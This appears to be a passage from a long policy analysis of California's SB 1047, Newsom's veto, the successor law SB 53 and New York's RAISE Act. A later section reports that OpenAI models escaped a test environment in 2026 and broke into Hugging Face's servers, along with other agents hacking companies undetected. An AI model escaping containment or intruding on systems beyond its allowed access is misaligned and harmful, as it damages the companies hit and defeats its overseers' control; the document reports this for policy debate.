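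Bommasani and colleagues rejected that restriction in the report for Newsom and counted predictions, simulations, adversarial tests and historical comparisons as evidence alongside observed harm. They wrote that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict reliably that it would do great damage. The comparison proves only part of their point, because physicists had a well-tested theory that predicted how powerful a nuclear explosion would be, while AI researchers have no comparable theory of how a model's abilities lead to casualties.

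Their comparison with the early internet is closer. Researchers were documenting computer crime and insecure systems by 1976, when the network was small and its users mostly trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that he reportedly intended only to count the machines online. It spread out of his control and compromised between 5 and 10 percent of all connected computers within a day. The government prosecuted Morris, but the weaknesses remained and were far more expensive to fix once the internet had become commercial.

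They also describe how oil companies predicted global warming quite accurately while telling the public that the projections were uncertain. The evidence existed before the harm was obvious, but the companies holding it had little reason to publish it. Like the tobacco case, this suggests that regulators should not rely on an industry to volunteer what it knows. The authors say explicitly that they are not accusing AI companies of the same conduct.

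But all of these histories are about dangers that turned out to be real. A fair test of early regulation would also include fears that proved mistaken and rules that did more harm than good. The report is therefore better evidence that early action can be justified than that it usually is. It made correspondingly modest recommendations, favouring public disclosure, outside evaluation, whistleblower protections and a system for reporting harmful incidents, and did not argue for or against any particular bill.

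Some opponents also held their own predictions to a lower standard than they applied to Wiener's. Lofgren warned that developers would stop releasing open-weight models and that companies might leave California. Her evidence for the second claim was that Meta had withheld one group of models from Europe. NetChoice and its allies dismissed catastrophic harms as theoretical but called the damage to California's economy "all too real", although the bill had not taken effect. Both sides needed evidence for their forecasts, since nobody had tried the law or the technology.

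### What the cited studies found

Unlike most of the bill's opponents, Lofgren cited research. She cited *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) for her statement that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties or dangerous weapons from advanced models. The paper examined earlier studies of how people might misuse open-weight models, including for biological weapons and cyberattacks, and concluded that the research was "insufficient" to show how much risk these models added beyond that of existing technology such as web search.

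That supports Lofgren's sentence if she meant only that the evidence was weak. It does not support the stronger impression that the danger was small, because the same gap in the research prevents anyone from concluding that the models are safe. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk low in some cases, but they expected it to change as models improved and asked for more studies. Lofgren also cited a federal report that, by her account, advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being and recommended actively monitoring them, and incident reports from developers would have helped with that monitoring.

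In the August 19 letter, Lofgren and Eshoo cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) as evidence of disagreement about the scope and definitions of AI safety. This short workshop paper does criticise a widely used list of safety problems, published by Dario Amodei and others in 2016, but for dealing too much with technical design and too little with how companies behave.

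One of Raji and Dobbe's examples is the Uber test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018. Uber's managers could check whether the people supervising its cars were paying attention, but rarely did, and federal investigators criticised the company's "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe also discuss a dispute over the privacy of Netflix customers, and doubt that Netflix would have been as willing to compromise without legal responsibility. They do not discuss SB 1047 or argue for delaying legislation. If anything, their cases support rules that make companies follow their own safety procedures.

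The third citation was the least accurate. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had "debunked" a report that found "emergent capabilities" and "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in language models. These phrases come from separate lines of work. "Emergent capabilities" goes back to *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), in which Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones did not. They argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from smaller models. "Sparks of artificial general intelligence" is from the title of a 2023 paper by Microsoft researchers about GPT-4.

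Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues, whose analysis Lofgren and Eshoo cited, argued that many of the sudden jumps known as emergent abilities came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a model gets credit only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 80 percent of the time will complete the task about 1 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed about 36 percent of the time. Steady improvement in the underlying skill can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

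This important criticism did not end the debate. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey first posted in 2025, found that smoother measures remove some of the jumps but not others. In October 2026, the textbook-style overview *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the suddenness of these abilities as contested.

The criticism would also be an odd reason to delay SB 1047 even if it were entirely correct. If abilities improve smoothly, developers can forecast them better, and tests of smaller models become more useful. The jump in the final score could matter too, because an attacker who needs 20 correct steps gains little from a model that usually gets one wrong.

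NetChoice and its allies relied on a weaker source. They quoted a claim that language models "pose no existential threat to humanity" because they cannot learn independently or acquire new skills. Their footnote cited a ScienceDaily news item rather than the study itself. The claim also had little to do with the bill, which was not limited to threats to humanity's existence. A person could use a model to plan an attack on a power grid without the model learning anything new on its own.

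The bill's supporters could be careless too. Gandhi wrote that AI systems had already given practical help with acquiring biological weapons, but named no study in the text. A year earlier, Amodei had told the Senate only that models could supply some of the missing steps, incompletely and unreliably.

### How the letters cited one another

Lofgren's letter had an immediate effect. Two days later the L.A. Area Chamber (2024) announced that it was joining the opposition, praised her, and repeated her mistaken claim about compulsory guidance in almost the same words. CalChamber publicised her letter that same day. On August 15 she and seven other House members wrote to Newsom that the methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy", as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) reported.

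Lofgren and Eshoo referred back to that letter on August 19, and OpenAI cited it two days later. NetChoice and its allies quoted it, SIIA and CTA linked to it, and CCIA, another trade association, listed its signatories in a statement. Newsom received many warnings that seemed independent, but on the scientific question several of them traced back to the same small group of legislators.

Gandhi accused the House members of echoing the industry's talking points. The timing is consistent with that, since by early May, about three months before Lofgren wrote, CalChamber's coalition had asked legislators to wait for NIST. Lofgren and Eshoo also said their committee's staff regularly consulted industry, along with academics and government agencies. But the House members could have reached the same view independently, because many researchers also thought the tests were poor.

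The associations cited very little science. SIIA and CTA's letter has two links, one to a commentator's newsletter and the other to the House members' letter. The letter from NetChoice and its allies has four footnotes, which cite the House letter, the ScienceDaily item, a news article and a web page by one of the letter's own signatories. Wiener's reply to Lofgren has nine footnotes, but they cite news articles, company documents, Senate testimony and NIST publications rather than research papers. This is unsurprising in political letters, but it is somewhat inconsistent with a demand that the other side produce scientific proof.

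Tran and colleagues found a similar pattern on a much larger scale. They collected 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, leaving out short submissions and duplicates from mass campaigns. They used a language model to find the citations and checked its accuracy against about 100 comments they had annotated by hand. They then compared different kinds of commenters, adjusting for comment length.

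At equal length, comments from businesses contained fewer citations than those from any other group except individuals. Comments from universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations contained between 1.7 and 2.4 times as many citations of all kinds. Businesses also did not cite formal literature more than other organisations did. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses, and civil society groups more than three times as often. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than businesses, but not significantly more research.

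Tran and colleagues tested the worry that companies overwhelm regulators with technical information, and found little sign of it in these comments. They also say the results conflict "deeply" with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic. Their data cannot establish that, because they grouped all businesses together and did not examine how each commenter used a citation. The companies that asked for more evidence may not be the ones that cited little of it. A company may also know more about its own models than any published study reports, but a regulator cannot weigh that knowledge until the company discloses it.

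## Why did Governor Newsom veto the bill, and does his reasoning hold?

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, one day before his deadline to decide on it. In a short message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that AI could cause a catastrophe and that California should act before one happened. But he thought the bill covered the wrong models, ignored how people used them and was not based on evidence.

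### What he conceded

Newsom disagreed with opponents who saw no problem to solve and with those who thought California had no role where AI might threaten national security. He wrote that a California-only law "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. OpenAI's main argument had been that he should leave national security risks to federal agencies, and on that point he sided with Wiener.

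Newsom also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that the consequences for "bad actors" must be clear and enforceable. In his newsletter, Mowshowitz found this hard to reconcile with a veto, because the bill would mainly have made developers write, publish and follow such protocols. Newsom did not object to the audits, the incident reports or the whistleblower protections, and he did not call any of the bill's duties unworkable.

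### Is size the wrong threshold?

Newsom described a choice between regulating models by their cost and computing power and evaluating their "actual risks regardless of these factors". SB 1047 did both. It used cost and computing power to determine which developers had to test their models, and then used the test results to help determine whether a model was too dangerous to release. A developer could therefore have released a very large model if it turned out to be harmless.

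A threshold probably could not use actual risk alone, because nobody knows a model's risk until someone has tested it. Legislators would have to either require developers to test every model or select the likely dangerous ones by something known before testing, as SB 1047 did with computing power.

Newsom had a better point about flexibility, though he didn't spell it out. The state could have adjusted the compute threshold but not the $100 million floor, so it could not have extended the bill to a model that cost $20 million to train, even one that could help someone make a biological weapon. But the March version had no such floor. Wiener added it to satisfy other critics, which created the gap Newsom was criticising.

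### Do dangerous small models argue for a wider law or for none?

Newsom warned that smaller, specialised models "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered. This was plausible because developers can give a small model some of a large model's abilities at low cost by training it on the large model's outputs, a method called distillation. The researcher Ashwinee Panda, whom Mowshowitz quoted, expected distillation to bring many dangerous capabilities to small models and called Newsom's message "remarkably prescient".

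The natural response would be to regulate some small models as well. California inspects only dams above a certain height or capacity. A small dam can also kill people downstream, but that isn't a reason to stop inspecting the large ones. Distillation is also a reason to start with large models. If a small model gets its dangerous abilities from a large one, the large model's developer has the first chance to find them.

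Newsom preferred no law to a partial one because, he argued, SB 1047 could give the public "a false sense of security". That might have happened if legislators had treated the problem as solved and neglected small models. But he gave no evidence that it would, and he did not explain why people would be safer with no rules for the largest models. He could also have signed the bill and asked for a second one.

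In the same passage, Newsom worried about curtailing innovation, though a wider law would have curtailed it more. Senator Scott Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far", according to his office. The two criticisms are compatible, since a law can burden harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But Newsom didn't name any type of small model he wanted to regulate, and Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's suggestions while legislators could still change the text.

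Few commentators believed that Newsom had wanted a broader bill. The journalist Kelsey Piper asked whether a single person in California thought this was his real reason. Mowshowitz was sure that a lower threshold would have made a veto more likely, because Newsom had warned of the bill's "chilling effect" only weeks before. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, was the only person Mowshowitz found who took at least some of the veto message at face value. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, thanked Newsom for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", although he had just complained that the bill left small models alone.

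Newsom's later actions are mixed evidence of whether he believed his argument about small models. In 2025, a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which also applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so the argument did not stop him from accepting a compute threshold. But in November 2026 his administration recommended baseline standards for every AI company, so he may have meant the argument when he made it or come to believe it since.

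Newsom did not estimate how much the bill would harm innovation. Mowshowitz looked for evidence in share prices. On September 17, the day of the "chilling effect" remark, traders on the prediction market Polymarket cut the bill's chances from 46 percent to 20 percent, but shares of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, hardly moved. They did not jump after the veto either. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not expect SB 1047 to do much damage.

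This is a weak test, because if investors had thought the law would cost Nvidia 1 percent of its value, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances would have raised the share price by only about a quarter of a percent, far less than it moves on an ordinary day. OpenAI and Anthropic, which the bill would have affected more directly, had no publicly traded shares. The prices are still evidence against the most extreme predictions, such as the claim that the bill could "kill California tech".

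### Does judging a model by its use suit these harms?

Newsom also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Those are the right criteria for many harms. A company could use the same model to sort restaurant reviews and to sort patients in an emergency department, but an ordinary mistake would be likely to kill someone only in the hospital.

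SB 1047 dealt with harms that depend more on what a model can do than on where it is used. Someone who wants to make a pathogen can ask for help from a chatbot sold for homework and recipes, and a rule about hospitals or power stations would not apply to that chatbot. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, so a ban on using AI to make one would add little.

How a model is used still affects these dangers. A model can do more harm if it has access to the internet, and a company can limit risky functions to customers it has vetted. The bill accounted for this by letting a developer consider its safeguards when it judged the risk of a release.

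Newsom's claim that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" was misleading. Mowshowitz pointed out that it did not regulate functions. It required the developer to assess the model before release, and customers could then use the model for simple or difficult tasks without duties of their own. Newsom could fairly have said that a developer would face the full set of duties even if it meant to sell the model only for simple tasks, though the developer of a general-purpose model can rarely be sure that customers will use it only for those.

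Rules on use can also burden many more businesses. Ball, who did not want SB 1047 to return, warned against them for this reason. He cited a rule, stemming from one of Newsom's own executive orders, that companies seeking state contracts must document all their uses of generative AI. Newsom had also just signed AB 2013, a law on training data with no size threshold. A start-up that spent $2 million fine-tuning a large model would have had no duties under SB 1047, but AB 2013 requires it to publish a summary of its data if it offers the model to the public. If Newsom mainly wanted to protect innovation by small companies, SB 1047 was the less burdensome kind of law for them.

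### What was an "empirical trajectory analysis"?

Newsom refused to settle for a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but he probably meant a study that measures how models' abilities have grown and projects how they will grow. Such a study could help a legislature set a threshold. It might show, for example, that developers can now match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 operations while using a tenth as many.

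Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, because leading AI researchers had helped write it. Their involvement made the bill more credible, but it was a weak answer to the objection, because no study had found that danger begins at 10^26 operations or at $100 million. Those numbers were estimates, and Newsom could reasonably ask for better ones.

But Newsom asked for evidence while vetoing a bill that would have produced some through its test records and incident reports. He also didn't say what an analysis would have to find before he would sign a similar bill. The trade associations' appeals to research have the same weakness.

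But unlike most of them, he arranged for the research to be done. On the day of the veto he announced the expert group that Fei-Fei Li helped to lead. He also signed SB 896, which requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess threats from generative AI to critical infrastructure, including those that could cause mass casualties. The office of the Governor of California (2024) said that emergency officials were already studying the energy system with frontier developers and would study water and communications next. The expert group reported in June 2025, and on September 29, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which the Governor of California (2025) presented as a response to the group's recommendations. His appeal to research did lead to a law, though a weaker one than the bill he had vetoed.

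### How close were his reasons to the opponents'?

Most of Newsom's reasons had already appeared in letters to him or to legislators, though he did not simply copy the opponents' case. The closest match to his reasoning is the complaint by NetChoice and its allies that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse".

| Argument | Who had made it | What Newsom did with it |
|---|---|---|
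| Computing power is a poor measure of danger | CalChamber | Accepted it, and added that small models may be dangerous |
| Regulate uses or misuse, not models | NetChoice and its allies, CalChamber | Largely accepted it, but still wanted safeguards before any harm |
| The evidence is too thin | Eight House members, SIIA | Accepted it, and commissioned a report |
| Leave catastrophic risks to Washington | OpenAI, the House members | Rejected it |
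| Developers cannot answer for modified open-weight models | Mozilla, Meta, the House members | Did not mention it |

The last omission is surprising because that objection was the strongest one left after the August amendments. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, was still making it after the veto, when he told Roll Call that the bill would have made anyone who creates something "responsible for the impacts on the whole chain of innovation". That overstates the bill's duty to take reasonable care, but Wiener would have found the objection harder to answer than the complaint about small models.

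Newsom's veto message also used some of the same phrases as the bill's opponents. The House members had described safety methods as "still in their infancy", and he described the technology the same way. Pelosi and the software associations had called the bill well-intentioned, and so did he. These are stock phrases, so they are poor evidence that anyone drafted the message for him.

### The pressure on Newsom

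On August 15, eight California House Democrats, including Lofgren, Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom that the bill would create "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit", as Roll Call reported. Pelosi soon issued her own statement. She wanted California to lead on AI, but she called the bill "more harmful than helpful in that pursuit", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024).

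On August 28, before the Assembly had voted, NetChoice, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Bay Area Council and several other business groups asked Newsom to veto the bill. Chamber of Progress's *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) cited Pelosi and the House members as evidence of growing opposition. CalChamber, the software associations and the venture capitalists sent their own requests over the next two weeks. Andreessen Horowitz had reportedly also hired lobbyists with close ties to Newsom.

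The cost of all this is unknown. California requires organisations that lobby to report their total spending every quarter and to list the bills they lobbied on, but not to report how much they spent on each bill. Even a complete set of reports would not show what a company spent against SB 1047.

The bill's supporters campaigned too. Fortune reported that more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, endorsed the bill in the week before the veto. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA also backed it. In a letter of September 17, ParentsTogether Action (2024), a national parents' group, appealed to Newsom as a father and compared AI to social media and gun violence, where parents were "always playing catch up". Newsom had also heard from supporters including employees of the AI companies, Hinton and Bengio, and polls showed that a majority of voters favored the bill.

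Many observers thought pressure from the bill's opponents decided the outcome. CSET, a Georgetown University centre that studies technology and security, noted that observers named lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, and opposition in Congress, as key factors. Jacobin's *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) called the veto the result of an industry pressure campaign, and Transformer published an article titled *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*.

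The public record shows that the opponents asked for a veto, that they had access to Newsom, and that his stated reasons for the veto included several of theirs. The claim that they changed his mind is an inference, because no document or first-hand account has emerged in which Newsom or one of his aides says so.

Some evidence also suggests that Newsom needed little persuading. At a conference in Berkeley in May 2024, he warned that California could end up in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated AI or chased "a shiny object", a remark that CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues* (2025) quoted with approval. This was about three months before the House members and OpenAI wrote to him, although trade associations had been campaigning against the bill since March. He was also cautious about other technology bills, according to the Los Angeles Times's *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom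 hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). That year he and Democratic legislators drew criticism for shelving a bill to make Google and Meta pay news outlets. They instead accepted a deal under which Google and the state were expected to spend $250 million over five years on journalism and AI research.

Mowshowitz suggested that Newsom may also have been thinking of a run for president, and repeated speculation that powerful people did not want to give Wiener a victory, but admitted that outsiders could not know. Ball suspected that Newsom had timed the veto for a San Francisco 49ers game so that few people would notice. However, the signing deadline was the next day, which left Newsom little choice about timing.

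### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and got into the servers of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company that had criticised SB 1047 two years earlier. OpenAI called it "an unprecedented cyber incident", according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*. More cases followed, and by the end of September *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (Ortutay, 2026) listed incidents involving Google, Anthropic and Meta as well as OpenAI.

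SB 53 required developers to report critical safety incidents, but the state said the Hugging Face attack fell below the law's threshold, as Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that Newsom should have accepted SB 1047.

SB 1047 would very probably have covered the models, since OpenAI's most capable systems of 2026 are likely to have passed both of its thresholds. But its ban on using a dangerous model would have helped little, because the bill exempted use for "training or reasonable evaluation" and these models escaped during an evaluation. The state could have argued that a test with such weak containment was not reasonable, though no court had interpreted the phrase.

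The bill would still have required safety plans and yearly audits. An auditor might have noticed that the test environment was weak, but the bill set no standards for such environments, and an auditor checking compliance could have missed the problem.

The bill would have affected reporting most. Its 72-hour reporting rule covered failed controls and models acting on their own, if the event demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. OpenAI could have argued that breaking into one technology company is far less serious than mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The attorney general would still have had a good case, because a model that can escape from a test and break into another company's servers might do the same to a power company. The state could have fined OpenAI if it had also breached a safety duty and the breach had led to theft or damage.

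So Wiener was probably right that SB 1047 would have dealt with the incident better than SB 53 did, but there is no good reason to think it would have prevented the attack. California was also able to act after the attack without SB 1047. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). In November he sued the company, accusing it of building agents without adequate safeguards and monitoring (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

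The attack also exposes a problem with Newsom's argument about use. The models did the damage while their own developer was testing them. Nobody had deployed them in a hospital or power station, and no customer had misused them, so a law that applied only to high-risk uses would not have covered them.

### The order of September 2026

On September 18, 2026, Newsom responded with *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), which is more modest than the order for new safety rules that news reports described. Newsom told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to state law by November 16, and set 2027 deadlines for putting into effect two new laws on outside verifiers and auditors. As Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, those laws set standards for the people who check AI models but do not require companies to use them.

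Two of the ideas Newsom asked the agency to study, compulsory outside checks and a "kill switch", had been in the bill he vetoed. The recommendations, released on November 18, went well beyond SB 1047 in several respects (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

| | SB 1047 | Ideas in the September order | November recommendations |
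|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | Verifiers working inside the laboratories | Independent testing during training, development and deployment |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down its own copies | "Kill switch" that verifiers keep checking | State can order a shutdown in an emergency |
| Who sets the standard | Developer writes its own plan | Verifiers judge the standards used to check the plan | State sets baseline standards |
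| Incidents to report | Those that raise the risk of a critical harm | Add a range of loss-of-control incidents | Wider reporting |
| Who is covered | Developers of the costliest models | Mainly large frontier developers | All AI companies, for the baseline standards |

The agency also recommended a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input, and SB 1047 included no similar power.

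In 2024 Samuel Hammond predicted that the bill's opponents would regret rejecting a narrow law, and Mowshowitz agreed. They expected the replacement to be a large set of rules about particular uses. The November recommendations are stricter than SB 1047, but they would regulate the development of models instead, which is what NetChoice and its allies had objected to. The recommendations are not yet law. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation then, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

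Newsom can defend part of this change with what he said in 2024. He had asked for evidence, and by September 2026 he had it. In the order, he cited AI agents that hacked other companies, in some cases undetected for months, and apparent attempts by individuals to make biological weapons with AI. None of the reported hacks was a catastrophe of the kind SB 1047 described, so he also acted on his view that the state should not wait for one. But he has not explained how the change fits with his objection to rules that ignore how a model is used. None of the four ideas he sent to the agency depends on whether a model is used in a hospital or to write advertisements.

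Newsom's critics suspect political ambition, which could explain why he vetoed the bill when the industry opposed it and revived parts of it when voters were frightened. Kuang described him in 2026 as a likely presidential contender, and by then the public was alarmed about AI. But an honest change of mind after the attacks could explain the same decisions.

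## Did the companies support later rules that dropped what they had objected to?

On September 29, 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed its successor, SB 53. Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 omits most of what developers had attacked in SB 1047. It has no liability rule for catastrophes, no audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing a dangerous model. A company that had opposed SB 1047 because of those clauses had much less reason to oppose SB 53.

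SB 53 is a better test of the critics who had objected mostly to particular duties in SB 1047, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta and the trade associations. OpenAI had argued that frontier safety was a federal matter, and Andreessen Horowitz had objected to any regulation of model development. Both could oppose SB 53 without contradicting themselves, because it is a state law that regulates model development.

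### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Harms | Mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage |
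| Safety plan | Publish and follow; attorney general can read the full version | Publish and follow; state has no right to read what the company redacts |
| Release | None if an unreasonable risk remains | Allowed, with a public report on the model |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Shutdown ability | Required | Not required |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
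| Fines | Up to 10 percent of computing cost, then 30 percent, after harm or an imminent threat | Up to $1 million per violation, with no need for harm |

SB 53 also doesn't require operators of computing clusters to check their customers, or developers to consider what others might do to their models by fine-tuning them. According to the San Francisco Public Press, only five companies were large enough in 2025 for the main duties to apply to them: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

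In one respect SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047, because California can fine a company for ignoring its own safety plan even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic had asked for something close to this in July 2024. But a company that writes a weak plan and follows it does not violate SB 53, and the $1 million fine is small, at 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for a company that only just meets the law's revenue threshold. The San Francisco Public Press calculated that the fine comes to $20,000 per death for an accident that kills 50 people. That comparison is a little unfair, because the fine punishes a breach of the law's planning and reporting duties, and victims can still sue for negligence.

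Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that judges and juries could use the companies' published plans to decide what reasonable care means in AI development. SB 1047 would have required courts to consider the plans in this way, while SB 53 only makes them available.

### Who weakened SB 53?

The bill was stronger in July 2025 than when it passed. On August 29 the Assembly Appropriations Committee removed the outside audits, although these would not have started until 2030. Legislators also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. On September 5 they amended the bill again, and the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the changes. They included:

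- cutting the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million;
- dropping contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- letting companies send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state in confidence, instead of publishing them;
- stopping cities and counties from making their own rules on frontier models.

Another edit that day required companies to report the theft of a model's parameters only if it led to injury or death. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft matters even before anyone is hurt, because a thief with full control of a model can train its safeguards away. Legislators strengthened the bill on one point by lowering the casualty threshold in its definition of a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

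It is unclear who asked for most of these changes. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Anthropic gave technical help and Wiener talked to TechNet. When the San Francisco Public Press asked about individual edits, Wiener could not recall many details and his staff said they were "unable to answer these questions". No company has taken credit for a particular cut, so it would be wrong to blame one. But somebody wanted the audits removed even though they were already five years away, a delay that should have met any worry that the auditing profession was too young.

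The privacy committee heard the rewritten bill on September 11, with two witnesses on each side and two minutes for each, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly passed the bill 57 to 7 the next day, and the Senate passed it 29 to 8 on September 13.

### Who supported it

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last amendments, becoming the first large developer to do so. The bill made most of the changes that Anthropic had requested in 2024 and legislators had refused, including the 15-day deadline for incident reports, the narrower whistleblower protections and the removal of customer checks. Anthropic's support is good evidence that its objections on these points were sincere.

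Anthropic also accepted less than it had once proposed, since SB 53 has none of the liability that Anthropic's deterrence model relied on. The improvements it wanted were a better way to decide which models to cover, more detail about developers' tests, and a power for regulators to update the rules. It did not list liability or audits. Anthropic also wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047, a harsh description given that Amodei had told Newsom the bill would probably do more good than harm.

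OpenAI had already written to Newsom on August 11, before either round of late amendments. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, did not mention SB 53 by name in the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025). He asked California to treat a developer as compliant with state rules if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or made a safety agreement with a federal agency.

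This proposal was more constructive than Kwon's letter a year earlier, because a legislator could have written it into the bill. But OpenAI would have qualified immediately, since Lehane said it had announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with CAISI, the federal testing centre. The federal option was especially generous to developers. Testing was voluntary, so a company could have replaced a legal duty to publish and follow a safety plan with an agreement that required neither. The European code was closer to that duty. According to Transformer, it requires signatories to write safety frameworks, but not to publish them in full.

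Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, doubted that the company cared much about harmony between governments. He wrote on X that it had never "laid out a set of coherent principles for US federal AI regulation", and he suspected that it just wanted fewer bills. Lehane did have one good argument, about federal expertise, which Kwon had made earlier.

Legislators made a small concession to OpenAI in the final law, which lets the state accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. When Newsom signed the law, an OpenAI spokesperson called it "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", but added "if implemented correctly", according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

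Meta called SB 53 "a positive step" towards balanced regulation, in a statement quoted in KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes*. This fits Meta's complaints of 2024, since SB 53 dropped the duties that the company had called unrealistic for developers of open-weight models. But Meta spoke only after the bill became law, too late to help it pass. Google took no public position on SB 53, though it might have been expected to comment, since it had objected to the burdens of SB 1047 and the new bill had so few of them.

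| Party | Main objection in 2024 | Did SB 53 remove it? | Position on SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Enforcement over the quality of plans before any harm | Yes | Endorsed on September 8 |
| Meta | No standards, and duties for open-weight models | Largely | "A positive step", after signing |
| Google | Burden on AI development in California | Largely | None in public |
| OpenAI | A state should not regulate frontier safety | No | Sought an alternative route on August 11, guarded praise after signing |
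| Andreessen Horowitz | Regulates development | No | Critical after signing |
| CalChamber | Vague and unworkable duties | Largely | Opposed unless amended |

Andreessen Horowitz held to its earlier objection. Collin McCune, its head of government affairs, said SB 53 included "some thoughtful provisions" for start-ups but repeated that a law should not regulate how companies develop AI (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*).

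The trade associations did worst in this comparison. In September 2024, CalChamber and its allies told Newsom that they would support "something similar" to SB 1047 the next year. Wiener then offered a much milder bill, based on a report that Newsom had commissioned. CalChamber, TechNet and CCIA registered as "oppose unless amended", and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it outright. Legislators removed the audits and cut the fine by 90% after July, but in September all five groups held the same positions that they or their coalition had held in July. After the bill passed, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress asked Newsom to veto it.

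Their arguments had changed, though. In 2024 the bill's opponents had talked about liability and jail. Transformer heard that they were now complaining, mostly in private, about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. A different bill will draw different complaints, and it is reasonable to worry about a patchwork. But an opponent who finds a new objection each time legislators remove an old one has probably not been telling them what would win their support. "Some of these folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode (formerly Encode Justice).

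### New York's RAISE Act and California's audit laws

New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations and covered some models derived from larger ones. It let the state read what companies had redacted from their safety plans. It also required developers to report any incident, such as the theft of a model, that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if it had not yet hurt anyone.

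Anthropic supported binding rules in 2025 but did not support RAISE, the toughest bill proposed, which kept more of SB 1047 than SB 53 did. Jack Clark said that summer that the company had taken no position, but he worried that the bill was too broad and could burden smaller firms. The bill's Senate author, Andrew Gounardes, replied that it did not apply to smaller firms.

A New York governor can ask for amendments as a condition of signing a bill, according to MultiState (2025), a company that tracks state legislation. Kathy Hochul did so with RAISE, and signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to the California law. The fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed the result and called for a federal law to follow, even though New York had kept a 72-hour deadline for incident reports, a requirement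 Anthropic had asked California to drop in 2024.

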